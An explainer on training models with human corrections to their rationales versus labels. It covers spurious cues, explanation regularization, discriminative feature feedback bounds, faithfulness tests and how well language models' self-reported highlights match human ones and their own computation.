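# Human feedback on model rationales versus labels: methods and data efficiency

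## What labels and rationales are, and how the correction loop works

Human feedback on model rationales trains a machine-learning model by having a person correct the evidence behind its output, either alongside the output or instead of it. Ordinary training relies on *labels*, which are the correct outputs for examples, such as "positive" for a film review or "dog" for a photograph. A *rationale* is the part of an input that a person or a program marks as the evidence for an output, usually a few words in a text or a region of an image. Labels and rationales both take human time, so anyone training a model has to decide which to ask for.

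### One film review

Suppose a movie review reads, "Spielberg has made a masterpiece, and a very moving one," and its label is "positive". A person asked to justify that label would probably highlight "masterpiece" and "moving", and those highlights are called a *human rationale*.

Now suppose a model trained on a few thousand labelled reviews also outputs "positive". Software can estimate how strongly each word influenced that output, and the highest-scoring words make up the *machine rationale*. Say they are "Spielberg" and "masterpiece". The output is right, but "Spielberg" is bad evidence for it, because a director's name is no reason to call a film good. So the person strikes out "Spielberg" and adds "moving". These edits are a *rationale correction*, an instruction to the model to ignore one word and use another.

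*Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) fitted a simple word-counting classifier to sentences from film reviews and inspected the words with large weights. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" counted towards a positive label, as they should, but so did "animated" and "Spielberg". "Boring" and "failure" counted towards a negative label, but so did "Seagal", the surname of an actor in martial-arts films, which had a larger weight than "failure".

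Such a word is a *spurious cue*, a feature (here, the presence of a word) that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. Validity is hard to define. Wang and Culotta asked annotators whether, all else being equal, they would expect the word to be a determining factor in the label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, give a causal definition, in which a feature is spurious if changing it would not change the label. They also point out that standard statistical learning does not make this distinction. Training favors whatever predicts the label, and "Spielberg" may predict it as well as "masterpiece". Distinguishing the two words takes information beyond the correlations in the data, which a person who knows what a review is can easily supply.

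Spurious cues do little damage when new data resemble the training data. Researchers therefore test models on both *in-distribution* data, which come from the same source as the training data, and *out-of-distribution* data, which come from a different one. A classifier that treats "Spielberg" as praise can score well on more reviews from the same archive but misclassify negative reviews of a later Spielberg film.

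Kaushik and colleagues measured a gap of this kind. They paid crowd workers to flip the sentiment of film reviews without making needless changes, so details like the film's genre stayed the same. A neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of the original test reviews correctly, but only 55.7% of the rewritten ones. Guessing would get about 50%. The drop was smaller for BERT, which had already been trained on a lot of general text, so the harm from a spurious cue depends partly on the model.

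Hartmann and Sonntag (2022) note in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* that a highlight can convey only which parts of the input matter. One of their examples pairs a sentence about a blond child with the claim that the child has brown hair. An annotator can highlight "blond" and "brown", but needs a written explanation to add that hair is not normally both. Some researchers also call written explanations "rationales", but here the word means marks on the input.

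### Three different requests

People often run together three things one might ask of an annotator.

| Request | What the person sees | Reply for the Spielberg review |
|---|---|---|
| Label an example | The review | "Positive" |
| Mark a rationale from scratch | The review, often with its label | Highlights on "masterpiece" and "moving" |
| Correct a machine rationale | The review, the model's output and the model's highlights | Ignore "Spielberg", use "moving" |

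Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, separated labelling from highlighting to study how annotators work. Annotators labelled some film reviews, highlighted others that were already labelled, and did both for a third group. For a positive review, the instructions were to highlight the words "that would tell someone to see the movie". Annotators marked phrases rather than every relevant word. Under the instructions, they could skim the plot summary and did not need to go back for more.

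That leniency is sensible, but it makes the data ambiguous, because an unmarked word may be irrelevant or the annotator may have stopped highlighting. Many later methods ignore the difference. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, describe the common practice of counting every unmarked word as unimportant.

Corrections are less ambiguous on this point. In the debugging tool *XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022), a user clicks a word and chooses "remove" or "add", so each correction is a definite judgment about that word. But the user is reacting to what the screen shows, so useful corrections depend on the *faithfulness* of the machine rationale, meaning how accurately it reflects what determined the model's output. If "Spielberg" drove the output but isn't highlighted, the user sees nothing to correct.

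Highlights and corrections are forms of *feature feedback*, which is any human statement about which input features matter, either for one example or for the whole task. Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, showed people single words, without the posts they came from, and asked whether each would help to tell posts about baseball from posts about hockey. Lee and colleagues let users give both kinds of feedback. A user who finds a hate-speech classifier relying on the word "muslims" can remove it from one example or from every example that contains it. A statement about the whole task covers a lot of data but is less precise, because a word can be evidence in one sentence and irrelevant in another. Raghavan and colleagues also report that their participants found words without context a little hard to judge.

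### The loop, step by step

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, reduce the process to showing explanations, collecting feedback and updating the model, either once or repeatedly. With training at the front and testing at the back, it runs like this:

1. Train a model on labelled examples.
2. Pick an example and show a person the model's output together with its machine rationale.
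3. Collect the person's correction.
4. Update the model so that it relies less on the words the person removed and more on the words the person added.
5. Test the new model, in-distribution and out-of-distribution.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the model is good enough or the money runs out.

The person in step 3 need not be the developer. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni give the examples of a medical records classifier, for which the developers would need to bring in doctors, and an email program that its own users correct as they use it.

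In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) set out what the person should do in each case. If the output and the rationale are both right, the person does nothing. If the output is wrong, the person gives the correct label and can leave the rationale alone. If the output is right but the rationale is wrong, as in the Spielberg example, the person should correct the rationale. Someone who supplies only labels cannot report this fault, because the label and the output agree.

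They also hold that a wrong output necessarily comes with a wrong rationale, which seems too strong for plain highlights. Two of the annotators in the study by Zaidan and colleagues sometimes disagreed about a review's label while highlighting some of the same words. One annotator took a passage beginning "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as support for a positive label, and the other took it as support for a negative one. A model could also highlight exactly the words a person would choose and still output the wrong label. A rationale is evidence for a particular output and means little unless the reader knows which one. When Lee and colleagues ask about single examples in their tool, they show only those the model got right, so that the person's rationale and the model's concern the same label.

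Step 4 needs a way of turning clicks into training. In the formulation of Joshi and colleagues, a machine rationale is a list of importance scores between 0 and 1, one for each word, and a human rationale is a list of the same length that typically holds a 1 for every important word and a 0 for every other. Because the lists line up, a program can measure the distance between them. *Explanation regularization* is training with an added penalty for that distance:

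total loss = task loss + λ × rationale loss

A loss is a number that training minimizes. The task loss grows as the model's outputs differ more from the labels, the rationale loss grows as its machine rationales differ more from the human ones, and λ sets the weight of the rationale loss. In Lee and colleagues' tool, a removed word gets a target score of 0 and an added word a target of 1. If the removed word "Spielberg" has a score of 0.8, its squared error is 0.64, and retraining pushes the score down. Other methods update the model differently. Teso and Kersting, for example, add copies of the example with the offending word changed.

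A complete run of the loop can be simple. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe one from 2016, by Ribeiro and colleagues, on a collection of newsgroup posts known for accidental clues, such as punctuation marks that appear more often in one topic because of the habits of the people who wrote about it. Crowd workers looked at machine rationales for ten posts and picked out words that should not have mattered. The researchers then deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. The loop ran three times, and the classifier generalized better after every round.

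Step 5 can easily lead to the wrong conclusion about whether a model "generalized better." If "Spielberg" also correlates with good reviews in the test data, a model that stops using the name loses a clue that works there. Wang and Culotta say they would not expect removing spurious words to raise accuracy on a random sample of the same data. A team that tests only on in-distribution data may therefore conclude that its corrections did nothing.

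### Where the idea came from

The idea began in document search. Search systems already let users mark relevant results and adjusted the query to match. In 1990 Croft and Das, in *Experiments with Query Acquisition and Use in Document Retrieval Systems*, called this "a very crude way" of finding out what a user cared about, since unrelated words from the marked documents could slip into the query. They studied what happens when users instead point out the important words and phrases. Researchers in text classification took up the same complaint. In 2004 Godbole, Harpale and colleagues, in *Document Classification Through Interactive Supervision of Document and Term Labels*, built a workbench in which users could label single words as well as whole documents and look through the classifier's word weights. On news stories, they found that "Reagan" counted as evidence for the topic of crude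 oil. Raghavan and colleagues then added questions about words to active learning, in which the program chooses the examples it wants a person to label. In 2007 Zaidan and colleagues returned to marks made in the document itself, which they named "annotator rationales". Their annotators did not have to judge a word in isolation or know what features the model used. Work on labelling words also continued, for example with the interactive system Settles described in *Closing the Loop* (2011).

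People in these studies mostly marked evidence without seeing what the model had relied on. In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) credit explanatory debugging, and its email-sorting prototype EluciDebug, as the first framework built explicitly around machine explanations, though the 2004 workbench had come close. EluciDebug displayed the words that separated work messages from personal ones and let users turn their weights up or down. In 2018, Teso and Kersting generalized the scheme to any classifier, for images as well as text, and named it explanatory interactive learning. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark the passages they liked and disliked in a language model's answers. The model rewrote the disliked passages, and each version of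 an answer formed a *preference pair* with the next. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, with one marked better, used to train a language model. Jason Eisner is an author of both this paper and the 2007 one, but the marks now sit on the model's output and explain a person's opinion of the answer, whereas a highlight on a film review is evidence for a label.

### Two questions

Does a model learn more from a rationale than from a label? And is that still true after counting what the rationale cost?

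The questions need different experiments. Hartmann and Sonntag cite work showing better models from the same number of examples, and other work showing better models from the same annotation time. An experiment that fixes the number of examples can show that rationales contain something useful, but it ignores the extra effort of highlighting. An experiment that fixes the *annotation budget*, the human time or money available for feedback of any kind, compares rationales with the additional labels the same person could have supplied instead. Experiments also need to specify what "learning more" means, because researchers have used human explanations for several aims, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. Hartmann and Sonntag's list of these aims includes efficiency, accuracy on data from new sources and less biased models.

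The time needed to collect a reason also varies. Raghavan and colleagues found that judging a single word took about a fifth as long as labelling a document. Adding highlights to a label roughly doubled the time for three of the four annotators whom Zaidan and colleagues timed, while the full protocol of CH-Wang and colleagues took only 9% longer than choosing the better of two answers. These figures should not be averaged, because the tasks and baselines differ. Both highlighting studies give much the same explanation for their modest overheads: annotators had already read the text and found reasons for their judgement, so they only had to mark them.

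## Why a highlighted reason can replace several labels

The label "positive" on the Spielberg review gives a model the right output but doesn't show which words justify it. From this one example, the reason could be "Spielberg", "masterpiece", "moving" or even "made". *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which parts of an input deserve credit for an output. A model trained only on labels has to solve it by comparing many examples, whereas a person who highlights "masterpiece" solves part of it directly.

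Suppose, as an artificial case, that every example has 1,024 yes/no features and the label is "yes" exactly when one particular feature is present. A learner that doesn't know which feature it is can build an example containing half of the candidates and ask a person for the label. Either answer rules out half of the candidates, so repeating this finds the feature after ten labels, because 2^10 = 1,024. No method can guarantee success with fewer, since a yes/no answer can't be relied on to remove more than half of the remaining candidates. If the person instead truthfully highlights the deciding feature, that highlight replaces all ten labels. If they highlight eight features, including the right one, the learner needs only three labels to finish the search, so the highlight replaces seven.

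Ten labels is a low estimate because the learner designed its own examples. With random examples, it would need about eleven on average if each feature were an independent coin flip. But real features are correlated. If "Spielberg" and "masterpiece" are both present or both absent in 99 reviews out of 100, a learner needs an average of 100 random labeled reviews to find one that distinguishes them. If the words always occur together, labels from that source can't distinguish them at all. A highlight does so immediately, so rationales help most when a spurious cue closely tracks a valid one.

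### Answers with several steps

Credit assignment gets harder when the output is a chain of steps. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) analyzed a learner trying to find a hidden solution of L steps, with S options at each step. Their measure of difficulty is roughly the longest series of attempts in which the learner can never tell, from feedback on earlier attempts, how good the next one is. The right-hand column applies their growth rates to S = 10 and L = 5, ignoring constant factors.

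| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows as | Ten options, five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Where the first mistake is | S × L | 50 |
| How to correct the first mistake | L | 5 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 |

Locating the mistake provides most of the saving, even without an explanation of how to fix it. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about data coverage, learning from final outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from feedback on every step, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. This is compatible with the figure of 100,000, which is for a learner that starts from nothing and almost never finds the complete solution. Good coverage means, roughly, that the data already include enough of what a good model would do. A model that sometimes succeeds therefore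 has less to gain from step feedback, though a polynomial factor can still mean a lot of labels.

In *CoT Information*, Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) give a way to calculate how many labels one example with worked steps can replace. A wrong rule that gives the wrong answer on 1% of inputs takes about 100 labels to expose. If its intermediate steps differ from the correct ones on half of all inputs, a couple of worked examples will usually expose it. Their measure is the negative logarithm of the probability that the wrong rule matches the right one on both steps and answer, calculated for whichever seriously wrong rule is hardest to catch. In this example, the measure is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. Dividing that by the error rate of 0.01 shows that one worked example is worth about 69 labels.

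In a simulation by Altabaa and colleagues of simple machines that accept or reject ten-symbol strings, the ratio was about 600. In another, where a rule computed each new bit from the previous eight, it was about 6. This hundredfold difference between two toy problems is a good reason not to expect a single ratio to hold in general. The ratio can't fall below 1 if the model can reproduce both the steps and the answers. But Altabaa and colleagues also describe a model that can learn the right answers but can't reproduce the steps. Training it to match both may fail completely, even though labels alone would have worked.

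### Naming the difference between two examples

*Discriminative feature feedback*, which Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, asks a person what separates two examples. One round goes like this:

1. A new picture arrives, showing a horse.
2. The program outputs "zebra" and, as its explanation, displays a zebra picture from an earlier round.
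3. If the output is right, the person does nothing.
4. If it is wrong, as here, the person gives the correct label and names a feature that separates the two pictures: the new animal has no stripes.

When there are many labels, it is easier to ask for a feature that separates a particular zebra from a particular horse than for one that identifies zebras in general. Stripes are enough to separate those two animals, even though tigers also have them.

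Dasgupta and colleagues' proofs about this protocol rely on an assumption about the features people name. Their *component model* supposes that the examples fall into m groups, that all examples in a group have the same label, and that any two groups with different labels can be separated by a single feature. One label can cover several groups. For example, "lives in water" separates fish from land mammals but not from dolphins, so land and marine mammals would be different groups. The model also assumes that a person who sees only one example from each of two groups with different labels will name a feature that every member of one group has and every member of the other lacks.

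The learning algorithm builds a list of rules from these answers. In a demonstration on 101 animals with 21 features, the first animal was a frog, so "amphibian" became the default output. The program then classified a worm as an amphibian, and the correction was "other, no backbone". It added a rule that animals with no backbone are "other". A termite also has no backbone, so the program classified it as "other", and the correction was "insect, six legs". The rule for "other" became "no backbone and not six legs". The program made 14 mistakes before it classified every animal correctly. A computer simulated the teacher and chose separating features at random, so a thoughtful person might have done better.

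Every mistake adds one condition to one rule. There are at most m rules, because each represents a different group, and each rule gets at most m conditions, because each further condition excludes another whole group. The program therefore makes at most m² mistakes. With ten groups, the limit is 100, whether the program has 21 features available or infinitely many, because it uses only the features a person has named. If the person names only k different features, the program also makes at most k × m mistakes. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020) proved in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* that no algorithm can improve on the m² rate in general.

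A NIPS reviewer of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018) objected that the protocol seemed to shift the whole effort of building the model onto the user. The objection has some merit, because the teacher supplied every condition in the final animal rules. But the teacher answered one narrow question at a time, only after a mistake, and never had to write a complete rule for "reptile".

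### One mistake or infinitely many

In the example with 1,024 features, a learner that uses labels alone needs only one more label each time the number of features doubles, so about a million features take 20 labels. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) studies the case where the list of features is infinite.

They compared two measures of difficulty. The *Littlestone dimension* applies to learning from labels alone. It is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best program that doesn't use randomness, when the opponent picks each example and reveals its label after the program has predicted it. The labels must fit at least one rule that the program considers possible. For the 1,024 features, the Littlestone dimension is ten. The *discriminative feature feedback dimension* is the corresponding number when the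 program also gives an earlier example as its explanation and, after each mistake, receives a feature that distinguishes the new example from the earlier one. The feature must be one that some possible teacher would choose.

With infinitely many features, infinitely many candidates remain after any finite number of labels. The opponent can always find an example on which the remaining candidates disagree, so it can make the program wrong in every round, which means the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

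With the teacher added, the program starts with two labelled examples, one with every feature absent ("no") and one with every feature present ("yes"). It outputs "no" and cites the all-absent example each time until that answer is wrong. The teacher then names the feature that separates the new example from the cited one, which in this problem is always the deciding feature. The program now has the complete rule and never makes another mistake, so the feedback dimension is 1.

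This construction favors explanations as much as possible, because a single answer reveals the whole rule. Bar Oz and colleagues also constructed the opposite case by taking an arbitrary label-only problem and adding a teacher whose only explanation is, in effect, "this is that particular example". The dimension stayed the same. An explanation can therefore replace infinitely many labels or none, depending on which feature the teacher picks.

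### Teachers who make mistakes

Now suppose the teacher is sometimes wrong, and up to k rounds contain a wrong label, a wrong feature or both. For labels alone, earlier researchers showed that the best achievable number of mistakes is k plus a term that grows as √(kd) + d, where d is the Littlestone dimension. Over a long run, the mistakes beyond the teacher's own become a negligible share of the rounds, so theorists call such a learner "no-regret".

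Feature feedback has no such general guarantee. Bar Oz and colleagues give a method that runs the algorithm designed for a perfect teacher and restarts it whenever it makes more than d mistakes, where d is now the feedback dimension. With k teacher errors, the method makes at most (k + 1)d + k mistakes. They also construct problems that can force any method, including randomized ones, to make at least (k + 1)d − k − 2. For d = 10 and 100 teacher errors, the upper limit is 1,110 mistakes and the lower limit is 908, while the label-only formula gives about 142 if its hidden constants equal one. Each teacher error can add nearly d mistakes, and for d of three or more, no algorithm is no-regret on every problem.

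The proof uses secret sharing, a cryptographic technique that splits a secret into pieces so that d pieces reveal it and d − 1 reveal nothing. Each feature the teacher names is one piece of the correct rule, and the pieces can be combined only if the program cited the same earlier example each time. If the teacher mislabels an example and the program keeps citing it, the features it gets back are useless, and the program cannot detect this until it has made d mistakes.

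Real annotators do not give reasons this way, and the component model is less strict. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) gives an algorithm for this model that makes at most m(m − 1) + mk mistakes, where m is the number of groups and k is the number of teacher errors. Each teacher error can therefore add up to m mistakes. When every group has its own label, a randomized version makes at most 2m(m − 1) + 6k mistakes in expectation, so the number added per error no longer depends on m. Teacher errors here include genuine exceptions, such as a penguin or a platypus. Dasgupta and Sabato found a case where treating exceptions as correct and giving them their own groups splits one group into more groups than there are features.

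### Highlights that narrow the choice of model

Poulis and Dasgupta (2017), in *Learning with feature feedback*, analysed ordinary highlights by modelling documents as mixtures of topics, only some of which predict the label. From labels alone, even finding one assignment of labels to topics that fits the data is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case. If annotators also highlight a predictive word or two, the program can just count how often each topic's words were highlighted under each label. When the predictive topics are equally common, the number of documents needed grows as P × ln(Tk), where P is the number of predictive topics, T is the total number of topics and k is the number of labels. With 20 labels and a fixed number of predictive topics, going from 200 topics to 2,000 raises the number of documents needed by only 28%.

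"Filibuster" is good evidence that a document is about politics, but few documents contain it, so the program counts the word's whole topic as evidence. This works if annotators don't repeatedly highlight words from the wrong topic or systematically avoid a useful one. In a small check with five annotators, in four out of five categories, the words they chose were more predictive than the words they didn't choose. The exception was items for sale, which some annotators confused with computer graphics and cars.

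Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, treat an explanation as a restriction on which models are allowed. Their guarantee has roughly this form:

test error ≤ lowest error among allowed models + 2 × complexity of the allowed set + sampling error

Complexity here measures how easily a set of models can fit random labels. Suppose a linear model has many features, and an expert knows the right direction for its weights to within a small angle. The complexity term is then proportional to that angle and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so knowing the direction to within 0.1 radians (about six degrees) reduces the term as much as having 100 times as many labels.

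A slightly wrong explanation may exclude the best model, which raises the first term. More labels reduce the other two terms but not that one, so an imperfect explanation can help when labels are scarce and hurt when they are plentiful. Poulis and Dasgupta saw this in simulations, where generous highlighting sped up early learning but did some harm later. Irrelevant content is another problem. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) gives a bound for preference pairs with explanations, in which the benefit depends on the explanation containing little beyond what predicts the preference. In its experiments, detailed explanations were less efficient than general ones, and irrelevant ones hampered learning.

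### Usable features and annotation time

All these savings require a feature that the program can use. "No stripes" doesn't help an image classifier that receives only pixels and can't detect stripes. Dasgupta and colleagues allow any yes/no feature, including combinations of simpler ones, and suggest that neural networks can increasingly supply named features. The algorithms in these proofs also follow the feedback exactly, whereas a neural network trained with an explanation penalty may follow it only partly and so get only part of the saving.

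The results are given in examples, rounds or mistakes, not in annotation time. Poulis and Dasgupta assume that highlights come at "essentially no extra cost", but highlighting took extra time for most of the annotators timed in the study by Zaidan and colleagues. In the 1,024-feature problem, a precise highlight saves time only if it takes less time than ten labels, and a highlight of eight features only if it takes less time than seven labels. When two cues agree in 99 examples out of 100, a highlight that separates them could take as long as 100 random labels without losing time.

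## Choosing how the model shows its reasons

People can only correct the evidence they see, and there are several ways to calculate that evidence. Two methods may highlight different words for the same output of the same model. Methods also differ in how much computation they need and in how corrections are fed back into training.

### Five ways to produce a highlight

The simplest way to show a model's reasons is *input times gradient*. A gradient is the rate at which the model's score changes as an input changes. For example, a linear classifier given the review "Moving Spielberg masterpiece" adds up one weight for each word and outputs "positive" if the total is above zero.

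| Word | Input (1 = present) | Gradient (the word's weight) | Input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Spielberg | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Masterpiece | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Dull (absent) | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |

The total score is 2.0, and "Spielberg" contributes half of it. This rationale is exact for a linear model because deleting the name lowers the score by 1.0.

In a neural network, each word enters as a list of numbers, so the program multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products. But a gradient describes only tiny changes around the current input. Suppose a score counts the words of praise in a review but can't go above 1. If the review contains both "moving" and "masterpiece", slightly changing either word doesn't affect the score, so both words get zero. *Integrated gradients* avoids this by fading the words in together from a blank input and averaging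 the gradients along the way. Each word has a gradient of 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each gets 0.5.

*Attention weights* take almost no extra computation, because the model calculates them anyway. A transformer, the type of network used in BERT and most language models, processes text in layers, and these weights set how much each word contributes when a layer combines information. Researchers often display the last layer's weights. By then the representation of "masterpiece" also contains information from the words around it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) say this is probably why attention is often unfaithful, in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) gives an example in which most words' representations each produced nearly the same output on their own as the whole text did, so it hardly mattered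 which word got the attention.

*LIME*, the method behind the newsgroup experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, explains a prediction without access to the model's internals. It deletes random sets of words from the text, records the model's output for each shortened version and fits a small linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are the rationale. Researchers call the linear model a local surrogate because it approximates the original only for texts close to the one being explained.

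In *extract-then-classify* models, one network, the extractor, highlights words, and a second network chooses the label from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues regard these models as faithful by construction. The restriction can reduce accuracy. On film reviews, two such designs had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.91 and 0.86, against 0.97 for a model that read the full text. The extractor can also signal the label through its choice of highlight. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an extractor that selects a full stop for every positive text and a comma for every negative one. The second network can infer the label perfectly from these highlights, even though they explain nothing.

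| Method | Cost of one rationale | How a correction gets back into training |
|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | One backward pass (the calculation that finds gradients) | Through a penalty on the scores |
| Integrated gradients | One backward pass per point on the path, so 50 for 50 points | Through the same penalty, at many times the cost |
| Attention weights | Almost nothing | Through a penalty on the weights |
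| LIME | Often hundreds of runs of the model | Usually through edited training examples |
| Extract-then-classify | One run of each network | The corrected words become the extractor's target |

The penalty in explanation regularization is the rationale loss. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) say in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* that this loss needs a scoring method that uses little time and memory and is differentiable, meaning the program can calculate how the scores respond to small changes in the model.

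### One review or the whole task

A program can display a ranked list of the words that matter most across the whole task, instead of explaining one output at a time. For a linear classifier, the full list of weights completely describes the model, and a developer can spot "Seagal" on it without reading any reviews.

A neural network has no such list, because "moving" may count differently after "not". Averaging each word's scores over many reviews produces a list, but it can hide a fault that appears only in certain contexts. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe a debugging tool, FIND, that used only explanations of the whole model. It worked better on an obvious fault, gender bias in detecting abusive language, than on a subtler one, a sentiment classifier's trouble with reviews of a different type of product.

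Rationales for single examples can reveal such faults, but someone has to inspect each rationale. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest explaining a group of outputs together, such as all the false positives, though in 2021 they knew of no debugging study that had tried it.

### Two tests of faithfulness

The two usual tests delete words from the text and run the model again:

comprehensiveness = probability from the full text − probability without the highlighted words

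sufficiency = probability from the full text − probability from the highlighted words alone

The probability is always that of the label the model originally output. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness, because the model needed those words, and low sufficiency, because they were nearly enough by themselves. (Some papers, including the one by Hsia and colleagues, reverse the sign of sufficiency.)

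In the three-word review, the standard logistic formula turns the score of 2.0 into a probability of 0.88. Suppose the highlight is "Spielberg" and "masterpiece". Without those words the probability is 0.55, so comprehensiveness is 0.33. With only those words it is 0.86, so sufficiency is 0.02. Highlighting "moving" instead gives a comprehensiveness of 0.02 and a sufficiency of 0.33, so that highlight clearly fails. The highlight that includes "Spielberg" is right to pass because this model uses the name.

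DeYoung and colleagues ran both tests on film reviews, averaging the results over deletions of 1% to 50% of the text. They also measured how well each method's ranking of words matched human highlights, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Match with human highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Gradient | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| LIME | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
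| Random scores | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

Attention gave the most human-looking explanations and LIME the least, but LIME did best on both faithfulness tests. Someone choosing the most sensible-looking display would have picked attention. LIME also had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets, although that test favors LIME because both work by deleting words.

Deleting words also produces strange text, and how a model behaves on it may be a poor guide to how it behaves on real reviews. Hsia and colleagues exploited this by adding a program that recognized texts with missing words and changed the model's confidence only for those. The comprehensiveness of attention highlights on film reviews rose from 0.18 to 0.89, though the outputs and highlights for ordinary reviews did not change. Even random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65. An ordinary developer wouldn't build this,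 but the result is a good reason to compare methods on one model, with random highlights as a baseline, rather than compare scores between models.

### When the display changes and the decision doesn't

Suppose an attention display highlights "Spielberg" and the user strikes it out. Retraining pushes the last layer's attention weight on the name towards zero. But an earlier layer may already have copied information about "Spielberg" into the representation of "masterpiece", so the name can still affect the output. The display no longer highlights the name, so the user has no way to find the fault.

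Ferreira and colleagues looked for this problem in a transformer trained on sentences from film reviews. They penalized the model when one kind of machine rationale disagreed with human rationales, then inspected it with other kinds. The table shows agreement with human rationales, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Attention rollout combines the attention weights from all layers, and DecompX traces each word's contribution through the whole network.

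| Rationale used for inspection | No penalty | Penalty on last-layer attention | Strict penalty on attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Input × gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |

Penalizing last-layer attention more than doubled agreement on that display but left the other three almost unchanged, which Ferreira and colleagues call "hacking" the explanation loss. Agreement on a further method, ALTI, rose from 59.0 to 64.5, so there may have been a small real effect.

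The strict penalty on rollout changed what the model relied on, by every measure in the table, but it also lowered the F1 score on test sentences from 94.4 to 91.1 (out of 100). A milder, ordinary penalty on rollout avoided most of that loss, but agreement on rollout itself only rose from 27.9 to 28.7, so the corrections had little effect.

Accuracy alone would not have revealed any of this. The model with the penalty on last-layer attention scored 93.1 on full-length film reviews from a different dataset, up from 91.0, even though most of the evidence suggests it used much the same words as before. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) reports a similar gap in image classifiers, where penalties on explanations raised agreement with human rationales by up to 14 points on average but accuracy by at most 1.6.

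### Highlights that language models give for their own answers

Another option with a language model is to ask it which words decided its answer. This takes only one more reply and works through any chat interface. But the reply is newly generated text, not a measurement of the calculation that produced the answer.

*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) told models how many words to pick as reasons for their answers and compared the picks with human highlights. GPT-4 Turbo's picks matched the highlights with F1 scores of 53 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 43 for fact-checking and 61 for identifying medical occupations. Randomly chosen words scored 27, 34 and 22. The much smaller Llama-3-8B scored 29 on fact-checking, which is worse than random.

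*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) measures how well models' explanations agree with people's, using kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Four open-weight models mostly scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on short English film reviews, but only 0.12 to 0.24 on evidence about climate claims. The annotators of the climate data averaged 0.36 with one another, while DeYoung and colleagues report human agreement of 0.62 to 0.85 on six other datasets.

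The evidence on faithfulness conflicts. Fayyaz and colleagues masked the highlighted words and counted how often the answer changed. For three models fine-tuned to judge sentence pairs, masking the words the models listed changed 16% to 33% of answers, compared with 41% to 46% for words chosen by input times gradient and 27% to 28% for random words. Two of the three models therefore did worse than random at identifying the words that affected their answers. Part of the shortfall came from replies that listed the wrong number of words, or words that weren't in the text.

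Fine-tuning was necessary for a fair test because, before it, two of the models gave nearly every sentence pair the same label. Masking the entire text changed fewer than 2% of their answers, so no highlight could have passed. Fayyaz and colleagues suspect that weak classifiers like these explain some of the inconsistent results in earlier studies.

Brandl and Eberle found that the models' own highlights were at least as faithful as human ones, and better than gradient-based scores at finding the first few important words. The gradient-based scores often favored formatting, such as the marker for the start of a text. But the comparison was uneven, because they first sorted the models' highlighted words by how much deleting them affected the answer, while the gradient-based methods used their own rankings. Deleting the models' highlighted words in random order had a weaker effect. A correction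 tool could also leave formatting markers out of its display.

One-word highlights do poorly too. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) asked two models for the most important word, and masking it changed only 12% to 25% of answers. These rates are low partly because few texts depend on one word. When a program tried masking every word of a tweet and chose the one that most reduced the model's confidence, the answer changed only 30% to 34% of the time. Training the smaller model to list the word the program chose raised its rate on tweets from 12% to 30%.

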